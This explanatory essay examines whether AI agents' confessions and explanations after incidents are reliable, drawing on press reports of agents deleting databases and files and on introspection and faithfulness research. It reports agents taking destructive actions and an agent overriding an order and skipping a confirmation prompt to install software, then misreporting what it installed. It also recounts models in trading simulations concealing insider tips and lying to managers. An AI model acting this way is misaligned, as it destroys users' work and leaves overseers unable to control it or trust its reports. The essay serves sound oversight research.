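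Crane did not hold the agent solely responsible. He blamed failures at both vendors and an industry that was connecting agents to live systems too quickly. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* pointed out that PocketOS had let the agent work with access to live infrastructure. Crane's account says that the task was in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system. Both can be true if the agent could get from staging to the live system. In that case, the important question is who gave it the means to do so, and the agent's confession does not help answer it.

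Press accounts of the PocketOS case also disagree on simple facts. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, whereas Crane treats Cursor as a separate vendor using Anthropic's model. ChatAI dates the deletion to Friday, April 25, but April 25 was a Saturday. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports an estimated three months of lost data, which matches what Crane said before the recovery.

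### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 an agent gave a better account of a deletion. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing past stock-options data. Ten went well, and the last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes without touching the working files.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds.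 The developer assigned 7,332 of these to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project.

The damage reached the folder where Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, stored the project's history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents.

When the script had finished, the agent told the developer, Craig, to stop and read its message: "I broke something." The log supports this claim about its own action. The message was vague about the damage, but it was not a response to an accusing question, which makes it better evidence than the Replit agent's reply to Lemkin. The headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the agent as apologising, but the other reports quote no apology.

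The agent wrote the script that produced the log, so the log is weaker evidence than an outside record would be. Scripts usually log deletions mechanically, though, so there is no particular reason to doubt the total. The division between mirror and live files comes from the developer. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss, and the Reddit post that started the story is gone.

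Several outlets ran the story, but this adds less support than it seems to because some of them relied on the same source. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA's article both credit TechRadar. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relied on the Reddit post and used the word "allegedly". The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to symbolic links, which are different from junctions. SC Media UK calls the file history unrecoverable, but Reddit users were suggesting recovery software and Windows's automatic snapshots. None of the reports says whether the developer tried these, though the Replit and PocketOS incidents should have prompted someone to ask.

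### Reasons and apologies

A chatbot can also offer explanations for events that it took no part in and could not observe. On August 11, 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After X restored the account, users asked Grok about the suspension. Grok told some of them that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Other answers cited a technical bug, X's rules on hateful conduct, or wrong answers that users had reported. Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it.

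Grok's answers were about somebody else's decision, so they were closer to claims about responsibility than to explanations of its own behaviour. No public evidence shows that the model had access to X's moderation records, and it may have been repeating guesses that users had posted. X published no record of the decision, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of the answers happened to be right. Musk also had an obvious interest in a dull explanation. A user who asked once would have received one confident answer, with no indication that Grok had given others.

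Benj Edwards used Grok and Replit as examples in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, which Ars Technica published that month and Wired republished. He argued that there is no consistent individual behind the chat window who remembers the event and can be questioned about it. A model's general knowledge of AI systems may not apply to the product it runs in, which may also have parts the model has no information about, such as a separate moderation system or a changing set of tools. Edwards also thought that Lemkin's alarm had probably shaped the answer he got.

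This is convincing about Grok and about the rollback. It goes too far as advice to people using coding agents, because the model can read a transcript in its context. Willison (2025) quotes an exchange after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude looked through the user's log and picked out the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in which `~/` stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone can check that answer against the log, and a different model could give an equally good answer by reading it. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* states that asking an AI to explain itself guarantees a lie. That claim is too strong for a question like "which command deleted my files?", though much easier to defend for "why did you run it?"

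Answers to the second question are often short and hard to test. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the agent as replying "Sorry, typo". But according to the same headline, the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. Misidentifying a folder is a different error from mistyping its name, and it needs a different fix.

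In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe shared an agent's admission that contains two versions of who was at fault. The agent first wrote that it had accidentally run a command that deleted the user's web app, then wrote in the next paragraph that the command "went rogue". The command was a standard Windows instruction that deletes whatever folder it is given and everything in it, so the useful question is how that folder came to be specified.

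OpenAI reached a more useful explanation by comparing incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's summary of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted files. Most commonly, the agent had full access to the computer without protective restrictions. The model tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI calls this an "honest mistake", but others can look for the same pattern in their own logs.

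Apologies are even weaker evidence, because a model will apologise for things that never happened. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the AI Weirdness blogger told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. No such conversation had taken place, but ChatGPT apologised. A model's confession to a real deletion may still be accurate, but an apology doesn't make it more credible, because the model would probably have apologised either way.

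### The installation at the University of Cincinnati

A research lab at the University of Cincinnati kept much better records than any of these users. Diego Cuadros built and ran the lab's system of six AI agents. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), he and Abdoul-Aziz Maiga reconstructed one incident from command logs, chat logs, messages between the agents and saved configuration files. The incident involved the lab's primary agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily operations. This agent could execute shell commands with no system to monitor or block them. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the system's work whenever Cuadros opened a session with it.

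About six hours before the incident, Cuadros had asked both agents about a new command-line tool for Google's office software. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown a need for the tool, and Cuadros decided to wait. The oversight agent then told the primary agent to stand down. The primary agent acknowledged the instruction, but no software enforced it.

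Cuadros later forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion, and asked for the day's insights. The agent said that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. Cuadros replied "continué", by which he meant "go on". The agent said in Spanish that with his approval it would install the tool, and ran the first command in the same turn.

| Minutes after the thread arrived | What the agent tried | Result |
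|---|---|---|
| 3 | Install the tool's add-ons, called skills | Stopped at a confirmation prompt |
| 4 | Repeat the command with an option that skips the prompt | 107 skills installed, registry of skills overwritten |
| 6 | Set up a login for the tool | Program not found |
| 7 | Install the program for the whole system | Succeeded |
| 9 | Set up the login again | Failed because Google's cloud software was missing |
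| 10 | Install that software with administrator rights | Blocked |

All 107 skills therefore came from one command in the fourth minute. At about the twelfth minute, Cuadros noticed, asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop.

The log excerpts contain an earlier account than the two the paper contrasts, the unprompted report and the debrief. When Cuadros objected that he had not approved the installation, the agent said that it had misread "continué" as permission. In the unprompted report, about eighteen hours later, it told the oversight agent that it had tried to install the skills "but the process failed because a necessary dependency" was missing, and it asked for a better way to manage such dependencies. When Cuadros later debriefed it, the agent described overriding a direct order.

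The unprompted message matches the log least well. In it, the agent correctly reported that the cloud software was missing and that it had no administrator rights. But it also reported failing to install 107 skills, and all of them were on the disk, along with the system-wide program it had installed. Cuadros and Maiga discuss the message mainly as a matter of framing, but it was also wrong about the state of the machine. A reader who believed it would have had no reason to look for anything to remove.

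The first review, which the oversight agent did about eighteen hours after the incident, missed most of the damage. Before the incident, the lab had 17 skills in 17 folders, all listed in the registry. Afterwards there were 124 folders, and the registry listed only the 107 new skills. The review found and removed the system-wide program, but the extra folders and the overwritten registry remained until a forensic review three days after the incident.

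Cuadros and Maiga fault the review because it covered installed packages but did not compare the files or the registry with their earlier state. Counting the skill folders would have been enough to raise the alarm. They don't claim that the message misled the reviewer. The oversight agent read the raw data and found the program on its own. As part of the first repair, the lab adopted a strict rule against changing the system, which the primary agent acknowledged, as it had acknowledged the order to stand down.

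In the debrief, one of the three accounts, the agent wrote that the article "was a key that fit a lock I was already holding", and diagnosed itself with "a classic case of motivated reasoning". Cuadros and Maiga analyse these passages but do not accept them as evidence of the mechanism. They call the debrief a generated narrative, shaped by Cuadros's questions and by what the agent had in its context after the incident. They rely on the logs wherever the debrief conflicts with them.

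The published excerpts support this caution. The agent wrote that its flawed logic was "likely" a certain train of thought, which suggests that it was inferring a motive from the events. It placed the order to stand down "earlier that day" in one passage and "yesterday" in another. It also claimed to have concluded that the lab's systems were brittle just before the article arrived, but in the published logs that conclusion first appears in a reply written afterwards. There had been real faults that day, so the agent could be right. The order still matters because it bears on whether the agent had already identified a problem when the article arrived or went looking for one because of it.

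The debrief also came after the primary agent's message to the oversight agent, and probably after the oversight agent's formal correction. If the correction was in its context, the primary agent could have described the incident as a policy violation without knowing why it had run the commands.

Cuadros and Maiga explain the incident as a "directive weighting error", in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed a specific instruction not to install the tool, because the article had made the general one more prominent. They note that the debrief is consistent with this. But in the debrief the agent says that the article "created a critical weighting error in my reasoning", so the label and the agent's statement may both come from the agent's answers, or both from Cuadros's questions. If so, their agreement is very weak evidence for the explanation.

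The paper bases its argument on the sequence of actions but acknowledges other possible explanations. The agent had wanted to install the tool six hours earlier, it had wide access, and models often resolve conflicting instructions badly even without such an article. According to the paper, only a controlled experiment that changed the article and kept everything else the same could isolate the article's effect.

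They argue for structured questioning because an unprompted report may repeat the view of events that the agent had while it was acting. That seems right about the order to stand down, which the unprompted message did not mention. It is less clear that the debrief was any better at reporting damage. The published excerpts cover persuasion, conflicting orders, the agent's change of role, the misread reply, the escalation and the agent's assessment of itself, but none lists what the agent had changed on the disk. Even with the fuller account from the debrief, an investigator could have left 107 folders in place.

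The agent blamed its own judgement and its failure to respect the chain of command. The configuration files point to other causes as well. The lab had no policy on installing software. One instruction told the agent to ask first about anything uncertain, and another told it to try to figure things out before asking, with no rule about which took priority. Cuadros had built the system, took part in the incident, questioned the agent and co-wrote the analysis, all of which the paper discloses. His statement of what he meant by "continué" is also a self-report, although his chat history supports it. The paper attributes the incident to failures of authorisation, of enforcing earlier decisions and of review, most of which people have to fix, and does not treat the agent's confession as conclusive.

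### What a collection of incidents can show

Counting how often agents' accounts are wrong would require many cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection devoted to agents, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, which is too early to include the case of the 48,000 files. The curators gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, research papers and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this test.

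Under these rules, ten articles about one event count once, which prevents one of the problems with the 48,000-file story. The rules don't show that the event happened as described. Kumar and colleagues state that a linked source and a quotation are not independent reproduction or proof. They report no measure of agreement because one curator made or settled the labels and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking them. They also flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 records, where it was unclear whether the agent acted, someone attacked it, or a person acted on what it had produced.

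The registry can show that a kind of failure has occurred, help people find similar cases, and show what testers overlook. For example, 92 of its records are safety failures with no attacker involved, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test for agents, begin with an attack.

These records cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without a disclosure. The share of cases involving actual harm also depends heavily on who published them. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

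The recorded incidents also depend on what people choose to publish. Of the 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 (95%) caused actual harm. The true share is probably lower, because developers who notice a bad command in time may not report it.

The registry has fields for the system, the sequence of events, the safeguards and the consequences, but none for whether the agent gave an account or whether anyone compared that account with a log. Someone could add this from the sources, but they are biased towards accounts that make good reading. An agent that reported deleting three files by mistake and restoring them from Git would probably not have made the news. The headlines on the cases above include "I broke something", "Sorry, typo" and "It Confessed in Writing". InternetUA reports that the 48,000-file post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and that a bot summarising the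 discussion remarked on how amusingly frank the agent's message was.

Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose agents give a dull, accurate report after 950 of 1,000 incidents and a dramatic, partly false one after the other 50. If the press covers one in five of the dramatic cases and one in 190 of the dull ones, it will cover ten dramatic cases and five dull ones. Two-thirds of the published accounts would then contain a false statement, compared with 5% of all accounts. Counting incidents also misses some false reports, because a false "all tests passed" that nobody checks never becomes an incident.

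The cases here are not enough to estimate an error rate for any kind of claim, or to show that statements about recovery are false more often than explanations, which are harder to check. Estimating a rate would require incidents chosen without regard to what the agents said about them, and records good enough to tell whether each claim was right.

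## Experiments on whether models can explain their own behaviour

In an experiment, researchers can cause a behaviour themselves, so they know the right explanation before they ask for one. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone tried it with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it. In another test, students read an extract from a novel, and most of them said one passage had added to its emotional impact, although cutting that passage made no measurable difference. Students who had read a version without the passage predicted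 about the same effect as the others had reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

Some surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres between the two halves of the brain, which left each half without access to what the other had seen. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a patient whose left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and a picture of a shovel with his left. Asked why, he readily explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) mentions a patient who stood up in response to an instruction given to the right hemisphere, then explained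 this as needing to stretch. Both patients knew what they had done, but they explained it without having access to the reason.

### Hints missing from the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues applied this design to language models in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added features to the prompt that pushed a model towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the answer labels of the worked examples or an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning argued for those answers without mentioning the added features.

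Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and added six kinds of hint that pointed to one of the options, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer in the metadata. If a model switched its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

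Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward. These models used the hints more and more often, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer can evidently teach a model to use a cue without teaching it to report the cue.

The 25% figure does not apply to language models in general, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. Young ran the same kind of test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models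 acknowledged sycophancy hints only 53.9% of the time, which suggests that a model questioned after an incident may not mention that the question was slanted.

These rates also depend on the grading method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A ten-point difference between two models tested in different studies may therefore come entirely from the grading.

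Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could instead arise because final answers are short and a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, the gap matters in an investigation because users often see only the answer.

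A model's mention of a cue also doesn't prove that the cue influenced its answer. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may mention a cue because it is objectionable and leave out the one it relied on. Baker and colleagues argued that a model's reasoning can still reveal behaviour that matters for safety, even when it describes the underlying computation poorly.

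### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that an explanation left something out, but not what the model computed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it did sums. This activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron usually contributes to many unrelated computations. The researchers built a substitute model that approximately reproduces the activity using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They could then trace how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

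For 36 + 59, they found two computations running in parallel. One was approximate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They repeated the analysis on this conversation and found the same features active as before. They propose that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, most of which presumably give the method taught in schools. Its ability to add came from automatic adjustments to its internal numbers,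 which nobody put into words.

Claude's account was partly right, since the last digits did play the part it described. But Claude said it carried a digit, whereas the researchers found that it made a rough estimate of the total. No ordinary check would catch this error, because the method Claude described also gives 95. Similarly, an agent's stated reason can fit the sequence of events without being why it acted. The PocketOS agent's wish to fix a credential mismatch would explain the command, but it may not be what led to it.

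The addition example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues put their success rate at about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Features in the substitute model are only hypotheses about the original model, so they tested some by intervening in the original. In one case, the model was using the same 6-plus-9 feature to predict the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes.

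In the example, Claude also gave a one-word answer with no written working. If it had worked the sum out in text first, that text could have influenced the result, and its explanation might have been closer to the truth. Lanham and colleagues measured this influence in other Claude models by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. According to Young, the effect varied widely from task to task.

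### Whether a model can beat an outsider

Nisbett and Wilson's study suggests a way to test for self-knowledge. Students who had not read the passage gave nearly the same account of its effect as those who had, so the readers' accounts probably contained no private information. If a model's statements about itself are more accurate than a well-informed outsider's, the model must have information the outsider lacks.

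*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers asked models about how they would respond to a given prompt, for example what the second character of the response would be, or whether it would favour the short-term option. They then gave the models that prompt separately and compared the responses with the predictions. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on sets of prompts it had not trained on. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

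Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched what it now did 35.4% of the time and what it used to do 21.7% of the time. This shift is difficult to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The models could not predict anything about themselves that depended on a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally producing the start of its answer and reading off the relevant property, which would work only for short answers. When asked whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a user asking "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The advantage of self-prediction therefore disappeared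 for sycophancy, one of the behaviours an investigator would most like a model to be able to report.

Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model has no extra advantage in predicting itself beyond being the most similar model available. That would explain Binder's results without introspection. This objection matters less in practice, because a model that is good at guessing its own behaviour is useful however it does the guessing.

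But predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, connected the two by asking whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the decision, and guesses what the first model will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

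NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases covering medical diagnoses, people's incomes, staff leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The models' explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' mistakes, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had made the same decision, these helped less, even when the other models were stronger. On this test the models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's students, whose accounts were no better than an outsider's.

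Some explanations were worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". The principle sounded reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. Only this second case showed that it wasn't following the principle it had cited. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

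An explanation can score well on this measure without correctly describing the model's computation, which is what the addition example tests. A predictor told that Claude carries the one would predict its sums correctly, even though Claude computes them differently. For many purposes, an explanation that predicts behaviour is enough. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a database again mainly needs to know what it will do, but a developer who wants to repair the part that went wrong needs an accurate account of the computation.

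### Concepts planted in the activations

A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether it can detect the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a technique called concept injection. To get a pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept might have inferred the injection from its own output.

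Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injection in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a correct report has a likelihood ratio of at least 7 or so. A denial is almost uninformative, because the model also failed in about 80% of the trials with an injection. Versions of the models trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty, sometimes gave many false alarms, so a positive report from them would be much weaker evidence.

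The wording of the question also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Only two of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had registered the concept. People questioning an agent after an incident are more likely to ask a vague question like this than to describe the exact internal event they suspect.

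Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles an incident more closely. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally it said the word was an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations on the earlier sentence, it often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

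So the model's judgement about whether it had meant the word depended on internal states from before the word appeared, and not only on rereading the conversation. This answers part of the question that the cached computation left open. Changing those states could also mislead the model, and it then invented a reason, much like the patient with the shovel. When an agent says a command was not its own, that is some evidence that the command came from elsewhere, such as from a different model earlier in the session. If the agent does accept the command, the reason it gives may still be invented.

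Several groups have repeated the injection test. Vogel got it to work in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, with suitable prompting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. The ability was strongest in the assistant persona that a model acquires in the later stages of training, which fits Lindsey's finding that models without that training did no better than chance.

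Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something was off but not identify what it was, and tended to fill in a common, concrete word instead. Similarly, an agent involved in an incident might correctly report a problem with its earlier reasoning but describe the wrong problem.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but questions whether it amounts to introspection. A model might represent that it is in an unusual state, or it might just react to irregularity and report the reaction. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the second explanation by citing evidence that models which pass the test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text. Its own results show that the effect is sensitive to the prompt. Adding a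 document about introspection helped one Qwen model but cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Lindsey describes models' ability to detect injected concepts as highly unreliable and says that much of what they add about how the injected thought feels may be embellishment. The success rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions about why a coding agent ran a command, because nobody injects concepts into the agent while it works.

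### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they learned to do it from human explanations, training them on better examples might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded how the small open model Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without hints like "Hint: A". They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

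Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half. The trained copy was right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model with the same training reached 58.1%, so being the same kind of model helped a good deal. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked about changes to the model's internal activations. The trained copy was right 64% of the time and the Llama model 54.1%.

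The improvement is large, but it covers narrow questions whose answers the researchers had already worked out by experiment. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that this kind of training may create a mechanism specific to the task rather than bring out an existing general ability. That distinction matters to an investigator only when the questions go beyond the training, as they usually will after an incident. Li and colleagues themselves say that a trained model's explanations need validation by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. An investigator who can remove the suspected cause and rerun the model doesn't need the model to predict what would happen.

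Li and colleagues' training concerns whether a model knows about its own behaviour, so it is separate from training a model to admit misconduct, which concerns the model's willingness to report what it knows.

### How often models guess

Unreliable explanations would do less harm if models declined to answer when they had no basis for an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures how often it guessed instead of declining. Leading models differ widely on this measure, so models evidently can decline.

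Guessing rates are only indirect evidence about self-reports. The questions are about the world, and the model has no transcript to consult, whereas an agent asked what it did can usually see at least part of a record. The rates also leave out the questions a model got right, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. If one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 60% of the rest, it gives six wrong answers. Another that knows only 40 and guesses on 30% of the rest gives 18.

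The biggest difference is that a model has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it can decline to answer. Models can do this to some extent with facts, and Lindsey describes earlier work that found a mechanism for recognising whether a model knows of a person or thing, separate from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it. It is doubtful whether a similar mechanism covers a model's own reasons. Claude had a familiar explanation of addition ready, and its reply gave no sign that it had detected a gap. A model that rarely guesses at facts could still explain every one of its actions with confidence, and nobody seems to have tested whether models that guess less about facts also guess less about their own reasons.

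### Actions and reasons

The experiments give no reason to distrust a model's answer to a question like "what did you do?" when it has the record in its context, since it mostly just has to read the record. Lindsey found that models could copy a sentence word for word while also reporting a concept he had injected into their activations over that sentence, so even this direct interference didn't stop them from reading the text. Errors about actions are more likely to come from text that has dropped out of the context, or from tool results that were already wrong. However, none of the experiments asked an agent to recount a long run of commands, and reading a long record accurately is harder than copying a sentence.

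Having the full transcript in context doesn't settle what caused a model's action. The hint was in the context in all of Chen and colleagues' tests, but the models usually left it out of their reasoning. It is better to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test its predictions. If an agent says it deleted a folder because it thought the folder was a temporary copy, it should leave the folder alone when the name makes clear that it isn't one. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures failed a test of this kind. Both of the Cincinnati agent's accounts of its installation could have been tested this way, but nobody did so.

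The experiments refute the claims that models have no self-knowledge and that asking a model to explain itself guarantees a lie. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own behaviour beat those given by stronger models, and in injection tests a model correctly named injected concepts in a fifth of trials with no false alarms. A model that had no more information about itself than an outsider has would not achieve either result. Song and colleagues' similarity argument weakens the evidence from self-prediction, and doubts about what injection tests measure weaken the evidence from those tests, but neither objection rules out self-knowledge entirely.

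The experiments suggest that models' self-knowledge is too patchy to settle why an agent acted as it did in a particular incident. The positive results come mostly from short tasks, such as a single word, a yes-or-no diagnosis or one planted concept. Binder and colleagues found that models failed to predict their own responses when these were as long as a film review. An agent that deletes a database may have first made hundreds of tool calls and produced pages of reasoning, some of which it no longer has. The experiments also leave out the latest models, which may do better. However, Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for the more capable commercial models to explain themselves more faithfully, so higher scores on other tests don't guarantee more faithful explanations.

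## Experiments on whether models disclose what they did wrong

An agent that gets an error message after running a command can report the error without any insight into its own computation, because the message is in its context. Researchers test whether models disclose such things by giving a model an opportunity to do something wrong, or a task it may fail, and comparing its report with the record. A false report is not always a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green. The model may now treat the claim as true or produce the words as a reflex, and neither would be a lie.

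### Denials under questioning

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as an AI investment manager at a simulated trading firm. The model was under pressure to perform and received an insider tip. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recounts that the model traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it to its fictional manager, although nothing in the prompt told it to lie.

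The tip was in the context, so missing information can't explain the false report. *When Agents Collude* (2026) later reran the scenario with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and printed its private reasoning. Before writing its report, the agent reasoned that it could not mention the tip, "to maintain plausible deniability". When the manager asked about the trade, it replied that "we were just lucky". Confabulation is a poor explanation because the transcript contains both the plan to conceal the tip and the false answer. However, this is a single example from a weak model.

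Shkolnikov argues that the GPT-4 experiment shows less than people think. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, with no aim of misleading anyone. GPT-4's answers also involved random sampling. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure, and changing the instructions changed how often the model traded. Shkolnikov proposes a more telling test, which is whether a model denies trades that took place more readily than it admits to trades that never happened. If it does, the benefit of the lie is probably influencing the answer, because only the denial protects the profit.

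This objection matters a good deal to anyone asking whether a model came up with the deceit itself, but less to the manager deciding whether to believe the report. Real agents also get their roles and targets from prompts, so a false report that the prompt encouraged is still evidence that deployed systems might make false reports.

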